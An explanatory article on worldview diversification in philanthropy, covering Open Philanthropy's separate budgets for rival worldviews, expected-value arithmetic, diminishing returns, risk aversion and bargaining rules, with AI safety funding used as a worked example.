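# Worldview diversification and separate budgets for rival models of AI risk

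## What does it mean to give each worldview its own budget?

Worldview diversification is the practice of putting substantial charitable funding behind each of several conflicting sets of beliefs, or worldviews, when a funder finds them all plausible and cannot settle which is right. In the stricter form, each worldview has its own budget, and the staff in charge of that budget choose grants by that worldview's standards alone. The usual alternative is to merge all the worldviews into one estimate of how much good each grant would do, and to fund the grants that score highest.

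Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Open Philanthropy worked mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that the organisation had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion by November 2025, when it changed its name. It had to choose between causes as different as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale within AI safety, where researchers disagree about when very powerful AI will arrive and what would keep it from causing a catastrophe.

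### Expected value and the blended estimate

Funders who want to do as much good as possible often compare grants by expected value. They calculate a grant's expected value by multiplying the good it would do in each possible case by the probability of that case, then adding the results. These probabilities are usually credences. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim being true, and well-informed people can have different credences in the same claim.

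Suppose a funder has $2 million for AI safety research, and two teams could each use all of it. Team A's project will help only if very powerful AI arrives within ten years. Team B's project will help only if it arrives later. The funder thinks each case is 50% likely. It measures benefit in points, and each point represents the same small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

| | First $1 million | Second $1 million |
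|---|---|---|
| Team A, if powerful AI arrives early | 20 points | 10 points |
| Team A, expected value at 50% credence | 10 points | 5 points |
| Team B, if powerful AI arrives late | 60 points | 50 points |
| Team B, expected value at 50% credence | 30 points | 25 points |

Both teams achieve less with their second million than with their first. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is common in philanthropy because funders tend to pay for the best people and projects first. For causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that beyond a certain level of funding, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

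Each expected value in the table is a blended estimate, meaning an average over both beliefs weighted by credence. A funder who goes by blended estimates gives both millions to Team B and expects 55 points. Team A gets nothing, even though the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that only Team A's work will matter. A funder who instead sets up a budget of $1 million for each belief supports both teams and expects 40 points, which is 15 fewer.

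The example is easy because both projects have the same aim and the funder can count their results in the same unit. Open Philanthropy's hardest choices were between grants whose results had no obvious common unit.

### What counts as a worldview

Karnofsky defined a worldview as "a set of highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. In his account, uncertainty between worldviews is a mix of empirical uncertainty (about facts), normative uncertainty (about morality) and methodological uncertainty (about how to reason, including how to handle uncertainty itself). The three are often hard to separate in practice.

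Karnofsky's main illustration compares people with hens. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy had estimated that campaigns to change company policies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. If this makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 years of hen life. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If the human year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns are still 100 times better, and if hens do not suffer in any way that matters morally, the campaigns are worthless. Better data on malaria or cages would do little to settle how much a hen's life matters.

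A funder can still calculate a blended estimate. *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, a January 2018 post by Karnofsky, works through an example. Suppose a funder has a 50% credence that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% credence that they count for nothing. The average is 0.5%, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 people to the same degree, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens is worse. Karnofsky called this way of choosing grants the "default approach" and gave several reasons for doubting it. One is that the two moral views may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit for comparing what matters under each.

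The same post shows how values and methods get mixed. One person might disregard animals because they believe people have special moral obligations to other people. Another might do so because they distrust any calculation that relies on an invented figure for the moral weight of a chicken. Both would fund the same charities. Karnofsky saw little room, however, for a human-centred view based on the factual claim that animals are not conscious, because the evidence could not justify much confidence in that claim.

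### From the 2016 idea to the 2018 plan

In 2016 Karnofsky defined worldview diversification loosely, as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". He added that this did not mean dividing the money evenly, but his essay gave no rule for how much each worldview should get. Open Philanthropy's staff funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. They roughly compared grants with the simplest alternative, giving the money to poor people as cash. Where they could not make that comparison, they asked whether a grant would noticeably strengthen its field. Open Philanthropy had enough money at the time to make every grant that met these standards, so it did not yet need a more exact method. Karnofsky recommended the approach only to large funders, and thought it made no sense for an individual giving $100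 or even $100,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy expected its giving to grow considerably, and the 2018 post was an attempt to become more systematic before that happened. Karnofsky now proposed to divide the available capital into "buckets", most of which would follow a particular worldview. Three worldviews stood out:

- **Long-termist.** Staff judge a grant by how far it improves the odds that civilisation will do well in the long run. Much of the most promising work by this standard aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophes.
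- **Near-termist, human-centric.** Staff judge a grant by how much it improves human lives over a shorter period, and leave animals out of the calculation.
- **Near-termist, animal-inclusive.** The period is similarly short, but animals carry significant weight. In general this means counting a fish, bird or mammal of the relevant species as at least 1% of a human.

The plan's figures were tentative. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of all capital for long-termist giving and about 10% for what it called "straightforward charity", which would probably mean following GiveWell's recommendations. Straightforward charity was not one of the three worldviews. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version of the plan for general readers, uses the label "direct aid" and describes grants that clearly help the less fortunate without requiring many assumptions.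 Open Philanthropy also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy work and scientific research, for practical reasons. Farm animal welfare was to receive a substantial but unspecified share. The funders of Good Ventures kept the final decision.

The biggest change was in how staff would decide on a single grant. Karnofsky explained the old and new methods in EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), the transcript of an interview by the philosopher Will MacAskill at an effective altruism conference. For a long time Open Philanthropy had judged every grant against a single benchmark, GiveDirectly, a charity that tries to get $90 of every $100 it receives to a poor household. If a grant looked less useful than a gift to GiveDirectly, Open Philanthropy was better off keeping the money, because GiveDirectly could use practically unlimited amounts and would always be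 able to take whatever was left.

Under the new plan, each bucket needed its own "last dollar" benchmark. For the long-termist bucket, staff wanted something that could also absorb vast sums, and provisionally chose technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic, which they thought could take more than $10 billion. They estimated that it would cost $245 trillion per extinction prevented, or $2.45 billion to lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. Karnofsky called the number a guess and warned against comparing it with GiveWell's far more careful estimates. Staff did not yet have a figure for animal welfare. A proposal to reduce the risk of extinction now had to beat pandemic technology instead of cash for poor households.

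The list of worldviews has since changed. *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current account of its approach, lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. Scientific research, which the 2018 plan supported for practical reasons, now falls under its own worldview.

### Spreading money and dividing control

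Since 2016, the term "worldview diversification" has covered two largely unrelated reasons for a funder to support many different causes. Karnofsky's original essay includes both. The first is diminishing returns, and it treats worldviews as competing guesses about how to do the most good. The second treats worldviews as people with different values who have to share resources fairly.

Diminishing returns alone will spread money across causes, without separate budgets. In the conversation with MacAskill, Karnofsky described a funder who rates every grant on one scale and gives to the best cause until its returns fall below those of another. The funder then gives to that other cause, and so on.

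When a funder gives each worldview its own budget, the people who manage one budget don't have to show that their grants are better than the others' by a common measure. Good Ventures planned to imagine each budget as a separate person with different values, who spends the money on their own goals. Within each budget, returns still diminish, and staff still look for the best use of the next dollar.

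The two methods can produce identical grants. Suppose that Team B in the earlier example would achieve only 12 points with a second million, instead of 50. The expected value of that second million is then 6 points, less than the 10 expected from Team A's first million. A funder who uses blended estimates would therefore give one million to each team, as would a funder with two equal budgets.

If Team B hires more researchers and can again achieve 50 points with a second million, the funder with the single scale moves Team A's million to Team B. The funder with separate budgets leaves it in the budget for early arrival. Whoever manages that budget may give the million to Team A, find a better project that would help if AI arrives soon, or save the money for later.

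In *The train to crazy town* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell draws the same distinction. He contrasts central decision-making, which weighs the stakes under each theory by the theory's credibility, with giving resources to "subagents" that each represent one worldview. He describes the central method as liable to go "all in" on one option. A reader objected in the comments that it diversifies too, because each cause becomes less cost-effective as spending on it rises. Another reader replied that almost all decision makers in effective altruism work with sums too small for this to matter. If that is right, a small donor who follows the central method will usually back one cause, and needs some other reason to support several. The first reader's point matters much more for a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

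Coefficient Giving now treats incommensurable values and diminishing returns as separate reasons to diversify. It finds the first the most compelling, and thinks the second could apply even if all values could be measured on one scale. It generally divides money between worldviews according to how credible it finds each, and accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

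### Two divides within AI safety

Open Philanthropy created its buckets to separate broad aims, such as helping people now and protecting the long-term future. Karnofsky explained that within a bucket, staff would compare causes such as AI risk and biosecurity by that bucket's own measure. The buckets therefore don't settle whether the money for AI safety should itself be divided into separate budgets. That question arises over two disagreements in particular.

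Prosaic alignment research tries to make AI systems safe, assuming that developers will build them with methods like today's. Theoretical alignment research looks for mathematical or conceptual foundations meant to hold however people build the systems. Funders can rate the same research project very differently if they disagree about how much of today's technology will carry over to the most powerful systems.

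Timelines are beliefs about how soon AI will transform the world. A funder who expects this within a few years has reason to prefer work that can produce results quickly, while one who expects it to take decades can also fund slow basic research and the training of new researchers.

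## Why not fund whatever has the highest expected value?

A funder undecided between worldviews could spend its whole budget on the one with the highest expected value. Karnofsky made the case for this policy before explaining why Open Philanthropy did not follow it.

The case for funding whatever has the highest expected value rests on how much worldviews can differ in the good they would do. In the hen example, campaigns against cages are anywhere from 10,000 times as good as malaria prevention to worthless, depending on how much a hen's life matters. The two causes are roughly equal only if the value of a hen's year lies in a narrow range, which would be a coincidence, so a funder with perfect information would probably find one worldview far better than the rest. A funder who lacks that information can still bet on the worldview with the highest stakes, which may be one they think is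 probably false. A worldview that would, if true, do 10,000 times as much good as its rivals is worth about 100 times as much in expectation at a credence of 1%, and about 1,000 times as much at 10%.

This reasoning assumes that the funder is risk neutral. A risk-neutral funder cares only about the expected amount of good, and will accept a high chance of achieving nothing in return for a small chance of achieving a great deal. Most investors, by contrast, diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. Karnofsky saw no equivalent in philanthropy, where a funder that does no good suffers nothing like bankruptcy, and Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral. There is also a moral argument for risk neutrality. A person's second million dollars usually improves their life less than the first, but the thousandth patient cured of malaria gains as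 much as the first.

For small donors the conclusion is close to arithmetic. *The one charity theorem*, a short proof, treats the total good done as a smooth function *u* of the amounts x₁ to xₙ that a donor gives to *n* charities. If the donor has little money, no gift is large enough to change a charity's rate of return much, so

u(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ u(0) + r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ

where rᵢ is the good that charity *i* does with its first dollar. This sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest rate, and a split does equally well only if two charities tie exactly. Uncertainty makes no difference, because a donor who is unsure of a rate can use its average.

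### Ten worldviews and falling returns

A large funder's own spending changes how much good each additional dollar does. Karnofsky's example has ten worldviews and a budget of 10Y dollars, where Y is roughly the amount at which returns to a worldview begin to fall sharply. Spending Y on any of nine worldviews does an amount of good X, and spending it on the tenth does 5X. Spending 10Y on one worldview does only twice as much good as spending Y on it. Karnofsky calculates in a footnote that putting the whole budget into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5X, or 10X, while spending Y on each of the ten achieves 5X + 9X, or 14X.

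A funder can also do better than an even split, but finding the best split requires knowing the returns at every level of spending. A simple assumption is that *x* dollars do good in proportion to xᵃ, where *a* is between 0 and 1. If ten times the money does twice the good, then 10ᵃ = 2, so *a* is about 0.30. The expected good from the whole budget is then the sum of pᵢsᵢxᵢᵃ over all worldviews, where pᵢ is the funder's credence in worldview *i*, sᵢ is its stakes and xᵢ is the money it gets.

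If the next dollar would do more expected good in one worldview than in another, the funder gains by moving money there. At the best allocation no such move is left, so the next dollar does the same expected good everywhere. For worldview *i* that amount is the derivative, a × pᵢ × sᵢ × xᵢ^(a−1). Setting these amounts equal across worldviews and solving for xᵢ gives the rule:

share of worldview *i* is proportional to (pᵢ × sᵢ)^(1/(1−a))

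With *a* at 0.30, the exponent is about 1.43. Credence times stakes is five times as high for the best worldview as for each of the others, and 5 to the power 1.43 is about 10. The best worldview therefore gets about ten times as much money as each of the other nine, or about 10/19 of the total.

| Plan | Best worldview | Each of the other nine | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the best | 100% | 0% | 10X |
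| Even split | 10% | 10% | 14X |
| Last dollar equally good everywhere | 53% | 5% | 15.7X |

The funder in the bottom row has no separate budgets. It follows its blended estimates as returns fall and ends up supporting all ten worldviews.

How widely the money spreads depends on how quickly returns fall and how much the worldviews differ in value. If ten times the money did about three times the good (*a* = 0.5), the best worldview would get 74% of the budget. If it did about eight times the good (*a* = 0.9), the best worldview would get more than 99.99%. If the best worldview were 10,000 times as good as the others instead of five times, the other nine would together get about 0.002% of the money, even with returns falling as fast as Karnofsky supposed. The formula also slightly favors weak worldviews, because it makes the first few cents spent on anything almost infinitely productive. In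 practice, even a cause's best available grant does only a finite amount of good, and if that amount is small enough, a funder using a blended estimate will give the cause nothing.

Karnofsky accepted that falling returns would probably not make up for a gap of several orders of magnitude. But he thought the real gaps were smaller, and that plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value" once he allowed for doubts about his whole way of modelling the problem. Another of his footnotes shows how such doubts can close a gap. Suppose the funder's estimates are wrong, and one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but the funder doesn't know which. An even split then achieves at least 1,008X, because it is certain to include the 1,000X worldview, while putting everything into the apparent best achieves about 208X on average.

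A funder who knows about these possible mistakes can still use expected value by including them in the estimates. The apparent best worldview has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000X, a 10% chance of being worth nothing and an 80% chance of being worth 5X, which averages 104X. By the same calculation, each of the others averages 100.8X. The apparent best is then only 3% better than its rivals, and the formula above would divide the money almost evenly.

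Returns fall when a funder is large relative to the number of good projects and capable people in a field, and fields such as farm animal welfare are very small. The reader of *The train to crazy town* who argued against separate budgets also doubted that even Coefficient Giving is large enough to need to spread its money much, because the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025 was about 0.001% of the world's economic output, but that is the wrong comparison for most of its causes.

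### Donors who want to play safe

Some donors would split their money even if returns never fell, because they dislike the risk of achieving nothing. Lara Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) defends this attitude as rational. In Buchak's theory, a person values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability. In one of the paper's examples, the weight is the square of the probability, so an improvement with a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 0.64, and one with a probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.16.

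The same weights reverse the choice between the two AI safety teams described earlier. Giving both millions to Team B earns nothing if powerful AI arrives early and 110 points if it arrives late. The probability of late arrival is 0.5, which is squared to 0.25, so this option is worth 27.5 points. Giving each team one million guarantees at least 20 points, with a 50% chance of 40 more. Those 40 points are also weighted by 0.25, so the split is worth 20 + 10, or 30 points. The cautious funder therefore splits the money, even though the split has an expected value of only 40 points, compared with 55 for backing Team B alone.

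Buchak argues that ambiguity, the lack of a precise probability, can also justify dividing donations. Suppose the funder can only put the chance of early arrival between 20% and 80%. Someone with the strongest possible aversion to ambiguity judges each plan by its lowest expected value within that range, which is 22 points for funding Team B alone and 28 for the split.

*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar result from statistical decision theory. It assumes constant returns, so the result doesn't depend on falling returns. A funder who maximises expected value then puts everything into one cause, while a funder who follows the minimax rule, which minimises the worst possible loss, divides the money. Suppose that neither cause can do harm, and that a million dollars could do at most 300 units of good in cause A and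 100 in cause B. The minimax funder puts 75% into A. If A does as much good as possible and B does none, the funder misses out on 75 units per million, and the loss is the same in the reverse case. The post acknowledges that the best-case figures, which determine the split, "basically must be pulled out of a hat".

The usual reply is that caution is reasonable with one's own money but strange when other people's welfare is at stake. James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people who choose between lotteries affecting others should maximise expected welfare. In a comment on the statistical post, a reader illustrates the problem with two options. The first has a 60% chance of helping two people and otherwise helps nobody. The second is certain to help one of the two, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently cautious donor picks the second, even though it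 lowers each person's chance of getting help from 60% to 50%.

*Against Diversification* makes a related criticism of donors who want to be sure that their own gift makes a difference. To avoid the risk of doing little, they may pick a charity that is stochastically dominated, meaning that another charity offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total good and a better chance of reaching some.

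Risk neutrality has uncomfortable consequences too. In *The train to crazy town*, Yetter Chappell describes a prominent longtermist who was willing to take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of losing everything. Each such bet raises expected value by 2%, but after ten in a row, the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. Most people would refuse, and someone who refuses has some reason to doubt that expected value is all that matters.

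Even so, aversion to risk does not lead to separate budgets. Buchak's donor gives bad outcomes more weight, but still rates every plan on one scale and picks the highest. Open Philanthropy could not easily have appealed to risk aversion anyway, given its commitment to risk neutrality.

### Practical benefits of working in many causes

In the 2018 post that proposed buckets, Karnofsky raised four objections to the default approach of rating all grants on one scale. One was a practical objection about influence. Open Philanthropy wanted to affect how other philanthropists gave, and he thought working only on animals would greatly reduce its chances, because its whole reputation would be tied to a few very small, idiosyncratic fields.

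The 2016 essay lists several related benefits, the most important of which is option value, the ability to change course later. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's opinions to change over ten years, and an organisation that already has experienced staff in a cause can expand there much faster than one starting from nothing. Staff also learn from other fields. Criminal justice reform, which Open Philanthropy chose largely because progress seemed achievable, could produce visible results within a few years, while work on global catastrophes might never produce them. An organisation that works on several worldviews can also advise donors who share its general values but have different best guesses.

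A broad portfolio also makes it easier to tell whether a funder has good judgement. If each cause has a 20% chance of a major success, a funder with one cause will fail 80% of the time, and that failure is only weak evidence of bad judgement. A funder with ten independent causes has an 89% chance of at least one success, so if all ten fail, it has reason to think its estimates were too optimistic. Karnofsky cautioned that the benefit is limited, because ten is still a small number and the same people use similar reasoning in all of them.

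These are all consequences of giving, so a funder can include them in a blended estimate. The funder can credit a grant that trains staff in a neglected cause both for its direct results and for keeping an option open. Much of this value also costs little. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, and thought that further staff would usually add much less. That supports a small programme in each promising cause, which requires far less money than a budget proportional to credence.

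### Values with no common unit

Karnofsky's other objections to the default approach are more fundamental, because they question whether a single scale makes sense. One concerns incommensurable worldviews. Karnofsky illustrates it in the 2018 post with two ways of comparing people and chickens, methods A and B.

The funder described earlier is evenly split between an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken matters 1% as much as a person, and a human-centric view, on which chickens count for practically nothing. Method A measures everything in human lives. On average, a chicken is then worth 0.5% of a person, as before, so one person is worth 200 chickens. Method B measures everything in chicken lives. A person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and, say, a billion on the second, so the average is about 500 million.

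Both calculations use the same two views and the same credences, but their results differ by a factor of 2.5 million. Method A would probably send a lot of money to animals even with only a 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view, while under method B a 10% credence in the human-centric view has almost the same effect as certainty in it.

The contradiction arises because the average of a set of ratios is not the inverse of the average of their inverses. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* discusses this difficulty, which is named after an older puzzle. A person holds one of two envelopes and knows that one contains twice as much money as the other. They reason that the other envelope is equally likely to hold half or double their own amount, which averages 1.25 times as much, so they should swap. But the same reasoning would have led them to swap if they had picked the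 other envelope.

One reply is that method A is correct. People know from their own experience what suffering is like and how much it matters, but they don't know how far a chicken has anything similar. On this account, the human life is the fixed unit and the chicken's weight is the unknown, just as someone can be unsure how long a road is without doubting the length of a metre. Karnofsky also found method A more intuitive, and he was content to use a blended estimate for the factual question of whether animals are conscious.

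The reply works less well when people disagree about what makes anything matter. Someone who believes we have special duties to other people may have no doubts about what chickens feel. In its current account of its approach, Coefficient Giving describes a person who weighs animal and human suffering equally and who, in others' eyes, might miss what is distinctively bad about human suffering. It concludes that such views "disagree on what kind of thing matters at all", but acknowledges that this conclusion is controversial in philosophy.

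If values are incommensurable, the case for separate budgets becomes much stronger. The ten-worldview formula requires each worldview's stakes to be measured in a shared unit, and in this case no such unit exists. A funder can still set aside a share for each worldview and spend it as well as possible by that worldview's standards. Critics object, as much on grounds of waste as of values, that the funder is still making trade-offs between worldviews, but without checking whether they are consistent.

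### Distrust of the calculation itself

The default approach treats a sceptic's distrust of invented moral weights as one more input. It gives the sceptic's view a credence, perhaps 50%, and averages it with the animal-inclusive view. The result is another invented number, which may still favour chickens by a wide margin. In his 2018 post, Karnofsky called this question-begging because it takes for granted the method that the sceptic rejects.

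He made the same complaint about the long-term future. In the EA Global interview he said that preventing extinction might be equivalent to preventing 7 billion early deaths, roughly one for everyone alive. Counting everyone who might live in the future could make the figure a trillion multiplied by itself many times over. Whichever number the funder picks "ends up taking over the whole model". Someone who thinks speculation about the distant future has a poor record will not accept a result that depends almost entirely on such speculation.

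*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes an interview in which Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy described the blended calculation as a chaotic process, likely to end with either all the money or none of it going to chickens. When the interviewer remarked that nobody had found a rigorous philosophical justification for splitting the money, Berger replied that he trusted philosophy "a little bit less" and did not find the objection devastating.

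*We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* agrees that the philosophical evidence is weak but rejects falling back on common sense. A funder that does so still makes philosophical commitments but no longer states them. The post argues that relying heavily on intuition is worse than relying on weak philosophical evidence. As a middle course, a funder can treat a spectacular estimate as probably exaggerated and adjust it towards a more ordinary figure, in proportion to how shaky it is. Karnofsky mentioned such adjustments when he compared hens with malaria patients, and thought they would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

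Yetter Chappell defends splitting on different grounds. He grants that an ideal reasoner may be right to weigh every worldview in one blended estimate, but thinks this is too risky for people, who often miss the flaw in a plausible argument. If a funder gives weight to a worldview that deserved none, proportional shares limit the waste to that worldview's small share, whereas a blended estimate can let it direct the entire budget. This is a good argument for limiting how much any one calculation can control. Separate budgets are a simple way to do that, though a funder can get similar protection by keeping a blended estimate and capping the share of any single worldview.

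### The outlier opportunity

Another of the 2018 objections rests on the example of a funder with $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free eggs and GiveWell's top charities. A dollar spent on the campaigns improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while the charities need $500 to improve one year of human life by an equivalent amount. If a chicken counts 0.5% as much as a person, the campaigns do the equivalent of 5 human years of good per dollar. That makes them 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities, so a funder maximizing expected value would give them all the money.

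The funder then finds a promising rare-disease treatment that nobody else will pay for. For $1 million, it would improve 2 million years of human life, or 2 years per dollar. The grant would use only 1% of the budget and be 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual human-centred grant. But it is less than half as cost-effective as the campaigns, so a funder following the default approach turns it down.

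Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment. He proposed that a funder should accept a modest and ordinary loss by one plausible worldview's standards to achieve something extraordinary by another's. He suggested that the first money spent on any worldview might often qualify, because it pays for staff and the best grants.

A defender of expected value can point out that, on the funder's own figures, funding the treatment means giving up the equivalent of 5 million human years of good to gain 2 million. Anyone who still wants to fund it may not really believe that a chicken counts 0.5% as much as a person. The two options would do equal good if a chicken counted 0.2% as much, which is well within any honest margin of error. On this reading, the funder should replace the 0.5% figure with one they trust.

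If the intuition still holds after that correction, it supports an exception for rare and remarkable grants. A permanent budget for each worldview would guarantee funding for the treatment, but it would also pay for many ordinary grants that the principle doesn't justify.

### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky begins his fairness argument by treating worldviews as people with permanently different values. He asks what they would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knew how much money each would have. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device to work out fair principles for a society, though Karnofsky notes that his version differs.

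Suppose one of ten such people, chosen at random, will receive 10Y dollars and the others will receive nothing. Each person judges that Y dollars spent on their own cause achieves 1 unit of good and 10Y achieves 2. Without an agreement, the winner spends everything on their own cause, so each person has a 10% chance of 2 units, an expected value of 0.2 units. If they agree beforehand that the winner will spend Y on each cause, everyone is certain of 1 unit. The winner gives up half the good they could have achieved by their own standards, but the agreement makes each person's expected value five times higher.

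This argument works even when people's values can't be measured in a common unit, because each person only has to judge whether the deal is better by their own standards. But it depends on diminishing returns. If 10Y achieved ten times as much as Y, each person would expect 1 unit with or without the deal, and risk-neutral people would have no reason to sign.

The obvious objection is that nobody made this agreement. A funder's worldviews are possibilities that its staff and donors have in mind, and it is unclear whether a possibility can be owed fair treatment. If the worldviews are rival answers to a single question, such as whether chickens feel pain, some of them are wrong, and treating those fairly achieves nothing. The argument for fairness is more convincing when the worldviews reflect lasting differences in values. Karnofsky saw the choice between worldviews partly as a question of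 which sorts of people Open Philanthropy most identified with, and Open Philanthropy was deeply unsure of the answer.

People can accept the argument without agreeing to equal or fixed shares. Karnofsky suggested that the winner might give more to neglected causes, where money can change more. People who did not yet know which causes would have the best opportunities might also want a deal that moves money to those causes later. How the money is divided would depend on the bargaining rules.

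## How large should each budget be?

The size of each budget depends heavily on the method used to set it, as a short case in Karnofsky's 2018 post shows. In this case, a funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another. But if the less likely worldview is right, its best grants do 1,000 times as much good as the other's best grants would do if the other were right.

Suppose the funder has $100 million. The more likely worldview is human-centred and supports malaria prevention, and the other is animal-inclusive and supports campaigns for hens. Suppose also, for simplicity, that under each worldview only money spent on its own cause has value. Funders and philosophers have proposed several rules for dividing money in such a case. "Falling returns" in the table means that ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed for some causes.

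| Rule | Human-centred budget | Animal-inclusive budget |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $50 million | $50 million |
| Shares by credence | $80 million | $20 million |
| Shares by credence times stakes | $0.4 million | $99.6 million |
| Shares by credence, adjusted by a fairness agreement | $65–95 million | $5–35 million |
| Variance normalisation, constant returns | $100 million | nothing |
| Variance normalisation, falling returns | $88 million | $12 million |
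| Moral parliament, falling returns | $48–99.5 million | $0.5–52 million |
| Nash bargaining, with nothing as the fallback | $80 million | $20 million |
| Nash bargaining, with a lottery as the fallback, falling returns | $92.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Property rights | $80 million | $20 million |

### Equal shares and shares by credence

Karnofsky started with an equal split, which needs no common unit of value and leaves each view enough money for its most remarkable opportunities. He still considered it "blunt and unprincipled". Its obvious fault is that a view the funder barely believes gets as much money as one the funder is nearly sure of.

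His first refinement was to divide the money by credence, so that a worldview's share would match the probability that the funder would endorse it after long reflection. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) call this rule Proportionality in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Their main example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens near her home. They think she should support both in proportion to her credences, and they expect many people to agree.

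Expected value does not usually give that answer, because with constant returns it favours giving everything to one cause. Shares by credence do maximise expected value in one special case, when both views have equal stakes and returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. If the human-centred budget is h and the animal-inclusive budget is a, the funder in the 80/20 case then wants to maximise

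0.8 × log(h) + 0.2 × log(a)

If the two budgets are h and a, the next dollar adds expected good in proportion to 0.8/h in the first and 0.2/a in the second. These are equal when h is four times a, so the best split is $80 million for h and $20 million for a.

This defence of the rule is fragile. If returns fall as Karnofsky guessed and the stakes are still equal, the best split is $88 million and $12 million.

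Another limit of setting shares by credence is that it makes sense only if the resource can be divided and half a project is worth something. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooded mine, where ten giraffes are in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. The rescuer gives equal credence to a theory that counts every animal equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest. Leaving both open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, but dividing the bricks evenly, in proportion to credence, kills them all.

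### Multiplying credence by stakes

Dividing the budget by credence alone ignores the stakes, which sometimes looks like a mistake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If they only slightly prefer the taste of meat, they have good reason to order something else.

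If returns are logarithmic and stakes are unequal, each view's best share is proportional to the credence in it times its stakes. In the 80/20 case, this product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the human-centred view and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 for the animal-inclusive one, so the animal-inclusive budget gets 200/200.8 of the money, or 99.6%. If returns fall as Karnofsky guessed, it gets more than 99.9%.

The funder's credences then have little influence. If the credence in the animal-inclusive view dropped from 20% to 1%, that view's share would still be 91%. Philosophers call such decision rules fanatical. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who could save a child from malaria but has seen evidence that an "Against Hell Foundation" saves souls from eternal damnation. The donor has almost no faith in the religion behind the foundation, but the stakes are so high if it is true that a tiny credence could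 decide where the money goes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure that fanaticism is an error, because the alternatives also have strange results.

Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to compromise by giving worldviews with higher stakes more than their credence alone would justify, but less than a pure expected-value calculation would. He did not propose a formula. A budget halfway between 20% and 99.6% would be about 60%, but he gave no reason to prefer the midpoint to 30% or 90%. Multiplying by stakes also requires a common unit, and Karnofsky's two ways of comparing people with chickens showed how much the choice of unit can matter.

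### Deals the views would have made

Karnofsky used fairness agreements to move money towards good opportunities without a common unit. His argument from behind a veil of ignorance supports giving every view something, and the veil can also be used to adjust how much each view gets.

Suppose representatives of the two views meet before anyone has researched malaria or hens. Each knows that their cause will offer either ordinary grants, which do 1 unit of good per dollar by that view's standards, or excellent ones, which do 3. Both results are equally likely, and one cause's result doesn't affect the other's. The representatives start with shares of $80 million and $20 million. They agree that if only one cause turns out to have excellent grants, that cause will get $15 million from the other's share.

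Each representative has a 25% chance of gaining $15 million when the money is worth 45 million units, and a 25% chance of losing $15 million when it is worth 15 million units. The average gain is 7.5 million units each, which raises the human-centred view's expected total from 160 million to 167.5 million and the animal-inclusive view's from 40 million to 47.5 million. Each representative counts only in their own units, so nobody has to weigh benefits to people against benefits to hens.

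In Karnofsky's example of a deal, long-termist budgets would grow if the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation within 100 years seemed higher than one agreed level, and shrink if it seemed lower than another. A funder who now knows something about the risk can act as if representatives had agreed to the deal earlier. Karnofsky thought this reasoning favoured long-termist giving, because advanced AI seemed to make the present an unusually good time to influence the long run and few other philanthropists were working on it.

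Nobody wrote down their expectations beforehand, so to decide whether opportunities are "surprisingly" good, the funder has to guess what people who had not looked into the subject would have expected. A small change in that guess could move millions of dollars. Karnofsky said he was quite unsettled about how to identify such agreements in practice.

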